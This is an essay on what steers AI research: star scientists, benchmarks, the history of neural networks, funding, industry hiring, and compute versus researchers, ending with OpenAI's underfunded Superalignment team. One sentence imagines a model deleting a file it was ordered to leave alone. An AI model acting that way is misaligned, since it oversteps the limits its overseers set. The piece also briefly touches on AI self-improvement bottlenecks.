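The influence of admired individuals is harder to study, because a famous scientist may attract people to a field or may have joined it when it was already growing. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) got around this by studying the deaths of 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research. They compared how the number of papers changed in each small subfield where one of these scientists had worked and in similar subfields whose star scientist had lived.

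After a star scientist died, the number of papers by the star's former collaborators fell by about 21 percent, while the number by everyone else rose by about 9 percent. Within five years, newcomers had made up for the whole loss. They came from other fields rather than from among the star's old competitors, drew on different literature and wrote a disproportionate share of highly cited papers. The pattern also appeared when the death was sudden, so it is unlikely that the subfields were already changing because people expected the death.

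Azoulay and colleagues found little evidence that star scientists, while alive, kept outsiders out of their fields by controlling grants or journals. Outsiders seem to have been reluctant to challenge them. After a star's death, though, fewer outsiders entered fields where the star's collaborators could limit access to funding or publication.

If AI works similarly, the loss of a leading researcher would change a subfield's direction more than its output. But the economists warn against applying their results to sciences with a different structure, such as particle physics, where a few large teams share expensive equipment. Frontier AI is now more like particle physics than the small biology laboratories they studied. A newcomer with a fresh idea would still need access to a frontier lab's compute. The study also looked at researchers who died, and one who leaves a topic while alive may take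 colleagues along.

### In defence of keeping score

Reputation counts for less when there is a score. The linguists who looked down on statistical speech recognition had prestige and theory to support them, but they lost to a system that got more words right. Shared datasets also let people without money take part, because a rich institution pays for the data once and everyone else can use it. They also make it possible to check claims, whereas before 1987 an AI laboratory could sustain itself for years on a promising demonstration.

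Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, offers a limited defence of benchmarks in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*. When other researchers built a new ImageNet test set using the original procedure, the models' accuracy fell but their ranking stayed nearly the same. Hardt concludes that rankings are more trustworthy than scores. A benchmark may be a poor guide to how well a system will work in a hospital but still show which of two methods is better. That is enough to guide research if the task is worth doing. Raji and colleagues cite the researcher Kiri Wagstaff's complaint that many people had competed to classify irises and mushrooms with no apparent effect on botany or mycology.

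*Position* (Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues, 2026), a paper for ICML, accepts much of this defence but still argues for change. It says that benchmarks made progress comparable across labs and that adopting them was no mistake. Lotfi and colleagues worry about using a single rule to decide which ideas survive. They borrow the term exaptation from biology, where it means that a trait which evolved for one purpose later serves another, as when some jaw bones of early mammals became part of the ear. Ideas can also find new uses, but only if someone keeps working on them while they score badly. The LSTM, a neural network design, appeared in 1997 and attracted little interest for about a decade while the field preferred other methods, but it later powered voice assistants.

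An obvious objection is that benchmark-driven research produced modern AI. Lotfi and colleagues reply that this success depended on people who stubbornly kept working on neural networks through long periods when other methods did better. That is fair, but their examples all succeeded in the end, so they are evidence that a single rule delays good ideas, not that it kills any. Lotfi and colleagues concede that nobody can point to the ideas that were lost, and compare their case to protecting species before anyone knows which ones will prove useful.

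Lotfi and colleagues' more important argument concerns safety. Whether a photograph contains a bird doesn't depend on who is judging, but whether a system is aligned with human values depends on standards that people still dispute. A field that rushes to agree on a score for alignment may therefore optimize the wrong thing. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) offers some evidence that this is already happening. It cites a systematic study which found that many harmlessness benchmarks mostly measured a model's general capability, so a lab could climb such a leaderboard, and collect the prestige, by training a more capable model. Still, the line between the two kinds of question is less sharp than Lotfi and colleagues suggest, because some safety questions, such as whether a model deleted a file it was ordered to leave alone, also have answers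 that don't depend on who is judging.

One proposed remedy is to run several scoring rules side by side, so that a conference would accept the most original papers as well as those with the best results. Another is to write better tests for safety or for how well people and AI work together. But a new test changes little until respected researchers use it. Koch and colleagues found that most research communities had created more datasets than they had borrowed, but used the new ones less. In 2021, NeurIPS opened a track to reward people for building datasets and benchmarks. Koch's team doubted that such rewards would be enough without serious funding for less wealthy institutions. The paper in which they raised this doubt won a best-paper award in the new track, according to AIhub's *The life of a dataset in machine learning research* (2022).

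## What has made AI researchers change direction before?

Prestige tends to keep researchers on familiar problems, but AI research has changed direction several times. Researchers largely gave up on neural networks in the 1960s, returned to them after 2012, and then turned to large language models. Each shift followed a change in results, funding, hardware or the people doing the research.

### The retreat from neural networks

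Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at Cornell University, developed the perceptron in the late 1950s. It is a simple neural network that multiplies each input by a number called a weight, adds up the results, and outputs 1 if the total exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise. A researcher trains it by running it on examples and adjusting the weights when its output is wrong. The usual story is that Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT ended this research in 1969 with their book *Perceptrons*, which proved that such machines can't do some simple tasks.

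Minsky and Papert's mathematics was sound. Suppose a perceptron has two inputs and should output 1 only when exactly one of them is on. Each weight must exceed the threshold, and the threshold can't be negative because the output has to be 0 when both inputs are off. The sum of the weights therefore exceeds the threshold too, so the perceptron wrongly outputs 1 when both inputs are on. Minsky and Papert proved a more general result about telling whether an image has an odd or even number of lit points. A perceptron with one trainable layer can do this only if at least one of its units receives input from every point in the image, which defeats the purpose of combining small pieces of local evidence.

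Neural network researchers had known about such limits for years, according to Olazaran's *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (1991), which draws on interviews with many of the people involved. They also knew that another layer would help. In the two-input example, it is enough to add a unit that switches on only when both inputs are on and then subtracts 2 from the total. If the input weights are 1 and the threshold is 0.5, the total is 1 for either input alone and 0 for both together, as required.

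Nobody had a good way to train networks with several layers. Minsky and Papert wrote that it was their "intuitive judgement" that extending the perceptron to several layers would be "sterile", and they invited others to confirm or reject this. Their proofs therefore gave researchers a good reason to give up on single-layer perceptrons for certain tasks, but not on neural networks.

Many researchers had left neural networks before Minsky and Papert's book *Perceptrons* came out in 1969. Olazaran identifies three main groups. One, at the Stanford Research Institute, moved into robotics after funding for its neural network machine ran out in 1966. Another, led by Bernard Widrow at Stanford University, was by then applying its learning method to antennas and telephone systems. Only Rosenblatt's group was still building perceptrons, and he died in a boating accident in 1971. Minsky and Papert's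 arguments were well known by the mid-1960s and may have driven some people away before the book was published, but the groups were also having trouble getting their machines to work.

Funding made the retreat from neural networks harder to reverse. Rosenblatt's main sponsor was the US Office of Naval Research, which typically gave a project $40,000 or $50,000. ARPA (now DARPA) could give millions, but it had chosen rule-based, or symbolic, AI. According to *Neurons Spike Back* (Cardon, Cointet and Mazières, 2018), a small circle of symbolic researchers at MIT, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford received 75 percent of the money that ARPA and the Air Force gave to AI research between 1964 and 1974. Minsky and Papert later acknowledged that they had written *Perceptrons* partly because they thought funding and effort were going to waste on neural networks.

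More money might not have saved the perceptron, though. Marshall Yovits, who had funded Rosenblatt at the Office of Naval Research, told Olazaran that a large machine would have been pointless with the electronics of the time. Olazaran gives such obstacles too little weight. He assumes that scientists can always interpret evidence in more than one way, and that one side looks technically superior because it won the argument. But the lack of a training method was a real problem as well as a debating point. A funder in 1969 could reasonably have preferred symbolic AI, though that didn't justify supporting almost nothing else.

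In *A Sociological-Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*, Olazaran (1996) argues that people came to believe the proofs had settled the matter because symbolic AI had become an established and legitimate field. In 1976, when few people were left to develop a competing theory, two of the field's leaders, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, wrote that the absence of specific competing theories was evidence for their approach.

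### The return of neural networks

A few people carried on, mostly in psychology and neuroscience and often in Europe or Japan. Geoffrey Hinton, one of them, worked at four research institutions between 1976 and 1986 because few places wanted someone who studied neural networks. In 1986 he and two colleagues popularised backpropagation, a method for training networks with several layers. Minsky and Papert had expected the extension to several layers to be sterile, but backpropagation made it work. The method starts with the error in the final output and works backwards one layer at a time, calculating how a small change to each weight would affect the error. The training program then adjusts all the weights slightly and repeats this with more examples.

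The revival didn't last, according to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*. Yann LeCun, who had worked with Hinton, built networks that at one point read more than 10 percent of the cheques deposited in the United States. But they did badly on larger and more complex images, and many researchers moved to other methods, such as support vector machines, which separate categories by finding the widest gap between them.

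Publication data seem at first to contradict this story. Cardon and colleagues used keyword searches to collect about 106,000 publications on neural networks and 66,000 on symbolic AI, then compared how much other researchers cited each group. Neural networks overtook symbolic AI in the mid-1990s, long before 2012. In *The AI research space shapes country academic performance*, Zhou, Pan and Ke (2026) used software to sort 494,311 AI papers from 1990 to 2021 into topics. Multilayer perceptrons were the leading topic in the early 1990s and then declined.

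These findings are consistent if the main rival to neural networks had changed. Cardon and colleagues also mapped the 100 authors cited most in papers mentioning AI, linking those who often appeared in the same reference lists. An algorithm divided the map into two communities. It placed Hinton and LeCun in the same community as Vladimir Vapnik, who helped invent support vector machines, another way of learning from data. So AI researchers had already begun to favour systems that learn from data over systems of hand-written rules when neural networks beat the other learning methods in 2012.

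The small group that persisted had support from the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, which backed Hinton after he moved to Toronto in 1987. In 2004 it began to fund a programme that he led, in which LeCun and Yoshua Bengio took part. It's hard to know how much this mattered, since all three had university or company jobs and might have continued without it. But the programme gave people with an unfashionable interest a reason to meet and an audience that took them seriously.

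Meanwhile, Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Princeton and later Stanford, was building ImageNet, a set of 14 million labelled images. A mentor told her she had taken the idea "way too far". She had no particular interest in neural networks. Support vector machines won the first two contests that used her data, in 2010 and 2011, with only small improvements. In 2012, Hinton and his students Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever entered a neural network, now known as AlexNet. It included the right label among its five best guesses for 85 percent of the images, 10 percentage points more than the previous year's winner.

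A French computer vision researcher described the announcement in an interview with Cardon and colleagues. Established researchers objected that the method couldn't work for recognising objects, and Krizhevsky, who was new to their field, didn't understand some of their questions. The French researcher felt that ten years of careful refinement had been more or less thrown away. Within months, Google paid $44 million for a company that Hinton and his students had set up. A few people had backed the method for decades, but most of the money and other researchers came after the result.

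### Was it a hardware lottery?

In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), the computer scientist Sara Hooker argues that a research idea sometimes wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. The return of neural networks is a good test of this argument because the idea was already old when it won. LeCun's 1998 network for reading documents had seven layers and 60,000 adjustable numbers. AlexNet had a similar design, with eight layers and 60 million adjustable numbers. According to a researcher whom Cardon and colleagues interviewed, Li asked LeCun at the 2012 announcement whether the new models were very different from his models of the 1980s, and he answered that they were exactly the same.

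Nvidia made graphics processing units (GPUs) for video games, which need many simple calculations at the same time. In 2006 it announced CUDA, software that let programmers use these chips for other work. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had in mind tasks such as weather simulation and oil exploration. Training a neural network with backpropagation also splits easily into many small calculations. Two GPUs let Hinton's students train a network hundreds of times faster than an ordinary processor could, Understanding AI reports.

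Hardware had been just as important in the 1960s, when neural networks lost out to symbolic AI. Digital computers carried out one operation at a time, which suited programs made of explicit rules better than networks of units working in parallel. The leading symbolic AI groups also had most of the access to those computers.

But suitable chips were not enough. Anyone could use CUDA from its release, yet downloads peaked in 2009 and then fell for three years. In 2009 Hinton's group used it to recognise speech, and he told a conference of about a thousand machine-learning researchers to buy Nvidia cards. The chips were also of little use without labelled images. Li and a student had calculated that Princeton undergraduates would need more than 18 years to label them. They finished in two years by paying people through Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks.

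Hooker's idea also implies that some other approach might have done as well on hardware that suited it. We can't test this with the 2012 result, because nobody had spent decades improving chips for neural networks' rivals. The result is evidence that neural networks were lucky in the hardware available, but not that they beat a better approach.

### The turn to large language models

Language researchers used to build separate systems for translation, answering questions and other tasks. In 2017, researchers at Google introduced the transformer, a neural network design that is easy to train on many chips at once. Over the next few years, researchers found that they could train one large transformer on a huge amount of text and then adapt it to many tasks, often with better results than the specialised systems.

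For *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023), Sireesh Gururaja and colleagues interviewed 26 language researchers about this change and earlier ones. They found a recurring cycle in which a promising method attracts many researchers, who work through the easy improvements. They also found changes with no clear precedent, including the field's growing dependence on the same few software tools. Shared software probably made it easier to join in, since researchers could download and adapt a trained model without learning how to build one.

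Zhou and colleagues found a similar concentration in the papers they studied from across AI. Research became more evenly spread across topics until about 2012, then more concentrated, which they think may reflect the rise of deep learning. Their data end in 2021, before the release of ChatGPT.

We can't tell from counts of papers whether language researchers changed their minds or newcomers outnumbered them. If they changed their minds, persuading the people in a field may be a way to redirect it. But persuading established researchers would accomplish little if newcomers took over, because others would arrive to do the popular work. Interviews only partly resolve this, since people who gave up on the field are harder to find.

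Results again persuaded most researchers to make this shift, but money was needed earlier. Hinton's students had needed two gaming graphics cards, while the largest language models needed more computing power than a university could afford.

### What it costs to change topic

*The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) estimated how much money would persuade a scientist to change topic, using grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Most NIH grants let scientists propose their own topics, but the agency also sets aside money for topics it chooses, such as treatments for opioid abuse. The economist Kyle Myers looked at which scientists applied for this targeted money and how close each topic was to their earlier work. He measured closeness with an algorithm that compares texts and gives more weight to rare subjects that the texts share.

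Myers inferred the price of changing topic from two effects on the decision to apply. Suppose, using invented numbers, that being one step closer to the chosen topic makes a scientist 2 percentage points more likely to apply, and that an extra $1 million in the competition makes the same scientist 0.5 points more likely to apply. A competition one step further away would then need an extra $4 million to be equally attractive. Large sums also attract rivals, who reduce everyone's chance of winning, so Myers first estimated how many competitors each scientist would expect and adjusted for this. Without this adjustment, scientists would have seemed to care less about money than they do.

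Scientists needed much more funding to make even a small change in research direction. A change of one standard deviation, a common measure of how much a group varies, required a fourfold increase in expected funding, or an extra $1 million a year, according to the abstract of an early version quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018). Myers's appendix to *The Elasticity of Science* gives the example of a virologist who has just tested a Zika vaccine on monkeys. To illustrate a range of two standard deviations, he lists possible next projects that include a dengue vaccine for monkeys and a method for tracking genetic changes in viruses, so the scientist would still be a virologist.

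*The Economics of Science* (Myers, 2024), a set of teaching slides, puts the elasticity of research direction with respect to expected funding at about 0.1, so 10 percent more expected funding changes direction by about 1 percent. *Scientist Led or Mission Oriented* (Myers, 2019), written for a general audience, estimates that a scientist would expect roughly $4 million to change direction by 30 percent, more than any common NIH grant provides.

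Myers also tested whether the money changed what the winners studied. He compared scientists whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of winning differed because of unrelated budget limits. The winners published more, and their work moved towards the chosen topic. It is less clear how long this lasted, because Myers wrote in 2019 that the changes faded after four to five years but described them as persistent in his 2024 slides.

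Even so, targeted grants may be good value, because Myers found that more productive scientists tended to pursue them. His estimates may also be too high for most topics. NIH staff told him they used targeted grants to fill gaps, so scientists may already have found those topics unattractive.

Scientists who change topic may lose some of their influence. *The Pivot Penalty in Research* (2025), by Ryan Hill and colleagues, covers millions of papers and patents. For papers, it measures a change of topic by comparing the journals a scientist cites in a new paper with those they cited in earlier work, on a scale from 0 (the same mix of journals) to 1 (no overlap). The further scientists moved, the less other researchers cited the new work. The pattern also appeared when outside events, such as the COVID-19 pandemic, drew scientists into new areas, which suggests that people changing topic when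 their careers are going badly is not the whole explanation.

In *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), a reviewer of an earlier version suggested that the timing of rewards or changes in journals' preferences might explain part of the penalty. The reviewer also questioned measuring pivots by journals instead of fields. The choice of measure matters for AI because researchers with very different methods publish at the same few conferences. Someone who switched from support vector machines to neural networks in 2013 might have kept citing the same venues, and so would hardly seem to have moved by the journal measure.

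Both studies probably overstate how difficult many changes of topic within AI are. An AI researcher can often change topic by writing different code, while a biologist may need new equipment costing over $100,000. Changing topic is likely to be harder when it makes an AI researcher's knowledge less useful, such as moving from training models to studying their effects on workers.

### What three shifts leave open

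Computer vision researchers took up neural networks after 2012 without being paid to switch, because keeping their old methods had become the riskier choice for their careers. Researchers had also left neural networks in the 1960s, when the work was going badly and there were better prospects elsewhere. People who want to redirect a field could therefore try to make the old direction less rewarding, which might cost less than paying each researcher to leave it.

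But all three shifts were changes of method. Computer vision researchers still wanted machines to recognise objects, and language researchers still wanted them to translate. None of the fields gave up a capability it knew how to build, so these cases are weak evidence about whether researchers would do so for the sake of safety.

The retreat from neural networks in the 1960s is the closest thing to a refusal, and it's hard to say how much it delayed. If more people had kept working on them, someone might have popularised backpropagation well before 1986. The 2012 result in image recognition would still have needed fast chips and millions of labelled images, so the delay there may have been short.

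Three famous shifts are also a biased sample. Hinton's persistence looks wise because neural networks eventually worked, but other researchers have presumably spent their careers on ideas that never did, and histories of AI seldom mention them. To learn how often persistence succeeds, someone would have to choose a set of unpopular research programmes in advance and follow them all.

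## How much do money and computing power limit researchers' choices?

A researcher who wants to work on a leading AI model now needs an employer that can pay for a data centre. Some people argue from this that the owners of capital decide what AI gets built. Others reply that very few people know how to use the data centre's chips, and that those people can choose their employer.

### Companies build the models

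Companies produced 11 percent of the largest AI models in 2010 and 96 percent in 2021. The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, uses a broader list of "notable" models, which the research group Epoch AI picks by hand for reasons such as technical advances or high citation rates. Of the 95 notable models released in 2025, companies made 87, universities made one, and companies and universities collaborated on five. OpenAI, Google and Alibaba accounted for 42.

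Universities can't match the companies' budgets. US government agencies outside defence allocated about $1.5 billion to AI in 2021. Quartz, reporting on Stanford's 2026 findings, puts private AI investment in the United States at $285.9 billion. Much of that money pays for products and data centres, so the gap in research spending is smaller than these figures suggest, but still very large.

Many researchers have gone into industry, where there is more money. About a fifth of new AI PhDs in North America took jobs in industry in 2004, and almost 70 percent did in 2020. The share was 63 percent in 2024, according to Stanford HAI. It fell because universities hired more people. Stanford HAI's data show that between 2022 and 2024, the number of new PhDs going into academia rose from 79 to 145, while the number going into industry barely changed, from 280 to 288. Two years is too short a period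 to tell whether this will last.

Companies are much less dominant in published research. Stanford HAI attributes 11.5 percent of AI publications in 2024 to industry and 68 percent to academia. The number of industry papers among the year's 100 most cited fell from 19 in 2022 to six in 2024. A lack of money therefore doesn't stop academics from studying AI, but it stops nearly all of them from building a frontier model. They also have trouble studying how others build one, because developers kept the training code private for 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025.

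### Narrower research

Employers can narrow the range of research topics just by hiring people for the work they want. In *A narrowing of AI research?*, Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2020) looked for signs of this in AI preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review. They used software to sort the words in the abstracts into several hundred topics, and compared the diversity of topics in papers that had at least one company author with that in papers that had none.

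They used three measures of diversity. Balance measures how evenly a group spreads its papers across topics. Weitzman diversity measures how different the topics are from one another, regardless of how many papers each has. Rao–Stirling diversity combines the two by taking the average distance between the topics of two randomly chosen papers.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that image recognition and language modelling are a distance of 0.2 apart, and that each is a distance of 1 from formal logic. A university that publishes a third of its papers on each topic has a Rao–Stirling diversity of 0.49. A company that publishes 50 percent of its papers on language modelling, 40 percent on image recognition and 10 percent on formal logic has a diversity of 0.26, even though it works on all three topics.

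Klinger and his colleagues drew repeated samples of 1,000 papers from each group, so that the larger group wouldn't look broader just because it had more papers. The papers with company authors were less diverse on every measure. Companies focused more on language, computer vision, online recommendations, advertising and the hardware for deep learning. They did less work on symbolic methods, health and the legal and ethical effects of AI.

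The evidence was weaker in a comparison of 188 individual organisations. Companies had lower diversity in 15 of the 18 versions of this analysis, but the difference was statistically clear in only five. Some of the narrowest organisations were leading universities, including MIT, Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and Berkeley. The profit motive can't directly explain their narrowness, which may come from collaborating with companies or from competing for prestige on the same benchmarks.

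Companies can also influence academics who never work for them. In the preprint data, papers with a company author averaged about 26 citations, compared with 14 for the rest. In *Analyzing the impact of companies on AI research based on publications*, Färber and Tampakis (2023) found the same pattern in a larger set of databases and confirmed that academics write the vast majority of AI papers. Higher citation counts don't prove that company money caused others to change topic, because researchers may cite these papers for being good or because they come from a famous lab.

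It is also unclear whether the narrowing did any harm. Klinger and his colleagues worried that the field might settle too early on deep learning, which they considered brittle and costly. Their data end in August 2020, and deep learning has achieved a great deal since. But as with Hooker's hardware lottery, nobody can test how the neglected methods would have done with similar support.

### What happens to researchers who move

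Companies' AI research may be narrow partly because of whom they hire. Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues (2021), in *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)*, found that academics were more likely to move to industry if they worked on deep learning or if their work had more impact. If hiring does explain part of the narrowness, some of these researchers would have worked on deep learning anywhere, and companies gave them the means to do more of it.

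*The private sector is hoarding AI researchers* (2025) finds that young, highly cited scholars from leading institutions are the most likely to leave for industry. According to Schneier on Security's *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”*, a model based on nearly seven million papers found that top-cited researchers about five years into their careers were 100 times more likely to move to industry in the following year than ten-year veterans with average citations.

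Academic prestige helps companies find researchers to hire. *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* (Miserocchi, Noray and Wu, 2026) compared researchers whose papers a leading AI conference had accepted with similar researchers whose papers it had rejected. An acceptance made a researcher 2 to 6 percentage points more likely to move to a top technology firm within one to three years. Conference reviewers therefore influence who gets access to the most compute, probably without meaning to.

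AI researchers publish much less after they leave academia. The Becker Friedman Institute at the University of Chicago summarises a study that linked the publications of 42,000 AI researchers to US Census Bureau records of their jobs and pay. Those who left academia for good wrote 65 percent fewer papers a year on average and filed several times as many patents. Their pay rose by 63 percent relative to similar people who changed jobs within academia. Miserocchi and colleagues estimate that moves to top firms reduce the number of published AI papers by about 1,000 a year.

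*The private sector is hoarding AI researchers* also finds that the movers' research tends to become less novel and have less impact. This may be misleading, because a company decides what its staff can publish. Someone who invents an important training method and has to keep it secret will look less creative than before. These studies do show that other researchers see less of the movers' work, so they have less chance to build on it or criticise it.

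Pay can support either side of the argument. The census study found that earnings at the top 1 percent level in industry rose from $595,000 in 2001 to $1.94 million, adjusted for inflation, while top academic salaries went only from $301,000 to $392,000. Companies with money can attract the people they want. But they wouldn't pay so much, let alone make the offers Meta made in 2025, if chips could do the same work.

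### The case that people are the scarce input

CSET, the Georgetown research centre, surveyed AI researchers in the United States about what held their work back. *Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024) reports 410 complete and 123 partial responses from a list of about 31,000 people. Asked about their project from the previous five years that had contributed most to their field, 90 percent of respondents rated specialised knowledge, talent or skills as very or extremely important to its success, compared with 52 percent for large amounts of compute and 51 percent for unique data. If their current project's budget doubled, about half would first hire researchers, programmers or engineers, while only about a fifth would first buy compute.

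Respondents also abandoned or rejected projects more often for lack of data or people than for lack of compute. Academics reported about as many hours of chip use as people in industry, though they may have had slower chips. According to CSET's own report on the survey, most academics didn't name compute as a major factor that could make them leave for industry.

These results are old for a fast-moving field, because CSET sent out most of the questionnaires in June 2022, five months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The results also describe AI research in general, while frontier models depend on a small and unusual part of it. The heaviest users of compute worried the most about not having enough. Gelles and colleagues accept that compute was already holding back progress towards more general models. They say that this affected a small minority of researchers, but that minority includes the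 people who build frontier AI.

Asking people what limits them can also understate the limits, because they may already have adapted to them. One respondent reported "intentionally choosing the projects where I'm not blocked by these things", meaning a lack of compute. Someone who does this never has to abandon a project for lack of chips and so hardly seems constrained, even though the cost of compute has determined which problems they work on.

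*Researchers United?*, an early 2025 Brookings essay, makes a more direct case for the importance of talent. It quotes an AI technologist's guess that perhaps 100 people in the world know how to make a state-of-the-art model. Because labs can't easily replace such people, the essay argues, staff have unusual power over what their employers build. It mentions that after OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman, employees got him back by threatening to leave in large numbers.

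The essay's author is a venture capitalist who has invested in AI for more than a decade. Such investors see the hiring market closely, but they also profit when talented staff leave to found companies, and the figure of 100 people is one person's guess. The author concedes that executives control training budgets, that probably no single employee could stop a release, and that others, often with similar ideas, replace those who resign. The OpenAI staff were defending their chief executive, so their success doesn't show whether they could have forced him to drop a capability.

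A historical comparison gives stronger evidence that people can matter more than equipment. In *Bombs, brains, and science*, Waldinger (2016) studied German science after the Nazi government dismissed many scientists and Allied bombing later destroyed university buildings. Neither loss depended on the quality of a department's research, so Waldinger could estimate how each affected scientific output.

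Waldinger found that losing 10 percent of scientists reduced output by 0.2 standard deviations in a lasting way, while losing 10 percent of buildings reduced it by 0.05 standard deviations, an effect that disappeared in the long run. Dismissals of star scientists did much more damage than other dismissals.

These numbers don't carry over to a frontier lab, because a team without chips can't train a large model at all, whereas many scientists of the 1930s could continue with a blackboard or a modest laboratory. The study also measured the departments' losses. The loss to science as a whole was smaller, because many of the dismissed scientists went on working in other countries. Similarly, a mass departure could badly damage one AI company without stopping others from building the capability.

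### How far can compute replace researchers?

Economists describe how one input to production can stand in for another with a formula:

Y = [aK^r + (1 − a)L^r]^(1/r)

Y is research output, K is compute and L is the number of researchers. The weight on compute is a, which is between 0 and 1. How easily one input can replace the other depends on r, which economists usually convert into the elasticity of substitution, s = 1/(1 − r). If s is high, a lab that loses researchers can make up for much of the loss with its existing compute. If s is close to zero, neither input is much use without the other. When s is exactly 1, r is zero and the formula as written is undefined, but it approaches K^a × L^(1 − a) as r approaches zero.

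Suppose the weights are equal, so a = 0.5, and both inputs start at 1, which makes output 1. Then 80 percent of the researchers leave, and the lab doesn't replace them or buy more compute. If s = 0.5, then r = −1, and the expression in brackets is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (1/0.2) = 3. Raising this to the power −1 gives an output of 0.33. The other cases work the same way.

| Elasticity of substitution | Output after 20% of researchers leave | Output after 80% leave |
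|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.89 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.89 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.52 |

The elasticity makes almost no difference when only a few researchers leave, because those who remain can still use the compute well. The loss then depends mainly on the weight a. If many researchers leave, the elasticity matters a great deal, because the lab has far more compute than its remaining staff can use well. If everyone left, output would fall to 0.25 when s = 2, and to zero when s is 1 or less. Knowing the elasticity is therefore much more important for people planning a collective refusal than for a single researcher thinking of quitting.

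The weight on researchers is also uncertain. The Council of Economic Advisers put labour at 29 to 49 percent of costs at frontier labs. When s = 1, a company that minimises its costs spends on each input in proportion to its weight, so equal weights imply a labour share near the top of this range. With a weight of 0.3 instead, losing 20 percent of researchers would leave output at 0.94, and losing 80 percent would leave it at 0.62.

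The formula also treats all researchers as equally good. If the best leave first, the loss will be greater than the formula predicts, as it was for German departments that lost their best researchers. Hiring reduces the loss, because a lab that replaces half of those who leave has only half the shortfall in staff.

### Two estimates from the same labs

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek to find out whether AI that does research could keep improving itself without more chips. The elasticity is also relevant to what happens when human researchers leave.

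Whitfill and Wu estimated how labs responded to changes in wages relative to the price of compute, using data on wages, staff numbers, compute and chip rental costs from 2014 to 2024. If wages rise by 1 percent relative to the price of compute, and labs respond by using 2 percent more compute per employee, the elasticity of substitution is 2.

One study estimated an elasticity of substitution of 2.58 between researchers and raw compute, which means compute could replace researchers rather easily. When the study instead counted how many experiments a lab could run at close to the size of its largest models, the estimate was −0.10. The study's model doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but this estimate was statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that neither input can replace the other at all.

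The two results differ because compute became cheaper while experiments became more expensive. If the price of a calculation halves but the largest models need ten times as many calculations (again, invented numbers), a full-size experiment costs five times as much as before. Over the decade, labs' spending on compute grew faster than their spending on wages. The falling price of compute makes it look as if labs chose to use it in place of people, but the rising price of experiments makes it look as if labs paid more for them because they couldn't do without them.

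With equal weights and an elasticity of 2.58, a lab that lost 20 percent of its researchers would keep 90 percent of its output, and one that lost 80 percent would keep 54 percent. With an elasticity of zero, output would fall in proportion to the number of researchers, to 80 and 20 percent of its original level. In this extreme case, the elasticity matters even when few researchers leave.

How much money and computing power limit researchers' choices depends mainly on whether they need near-frontier experiments or can learn enough from small ones. A careful researcher may be able to test an idea cheaply on a small model and predict how it will work at full size. But some ideas work on small models and fail on large ones, and finding that out requires an expensive test on a large model.

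Whitfill and Wu don't choose between their two results. The data on raw compute are better, but adding the size of frontier models shouldn't have changed the answer so much if the simpler version were right. Both estimates rest on only 27 observations, each covering one lab in one year, and on a crude assumption about research compute. Labs rarely disclose how much they use, so Whitfill and Wu took a press report that OpenAI's research compute was a third of its training compute in 2024 and applied that ratio to every lab and year. This effectively fixes the number of frontier experiments, so they acknowledge that the second estimate could be badly wrong.

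More recent work hasn't resolved the question. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) still lists both human labour and compute for experiments as possible bottlenecks. The data also end before AI systems took over much of the coding at frontier labs, so the elasticity may have changed since.

### A fifth of OpenAI's compute

The formula applies equally to researchers who keep their jobs but can't get compute. OpenAI's Superalignment team is the best-known example. The company set it up in July 2023 to find ways to control AI systems more intelligent than people. Its leaders were Jan Leike, a longtime safety researcher, and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder, who had helped build AlexNet. OpenAI promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years".

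The team had eminent leaders, a public promise and a goal that OpenAI called vital, but half a dozen people familiar with its work told Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, that it never received anything close to a fifth of that compute. OpenAI reviewed its compute budget every quarter, and researchers could ask for extra chips between reviews. Senior managers routinely turned down the team's requests. Bob McGrew, then vice president of research, relayed the refusals, and other executives, including Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took part in the decisions.

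The promise was also vague. Nobody told the team whether it meant 20 percent in each of the four years, 5 percent a year, or very little until the last year. It covered only the compute that OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Stanford HAI estimates that the world's AI computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If OpenAI's capacity grew at that rate, 5 percent of the July 2023 amount would have kept the promise on the second reading, but it would be less than half a percent of the company's compute two years later.

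Leike resigned in May 2024, two days after Sutskever's departure. Fortune reported that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities for some time. He wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI then disbanded the team and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, thanked Leike and said the company needed to keep increasing its safety work. They described an approach that put more weight on testing models under development than on theories about how to make future ones safe.

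Kahn's sources were anonymous, and several feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company. OpenAI didn't respond to his questions. But the sources agreed on the main point, both with one another and with Leike's public statements. They disagreed about when the trouble began. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire Altman and then stopped working at the company. Another said the team had lacked compute from the start.

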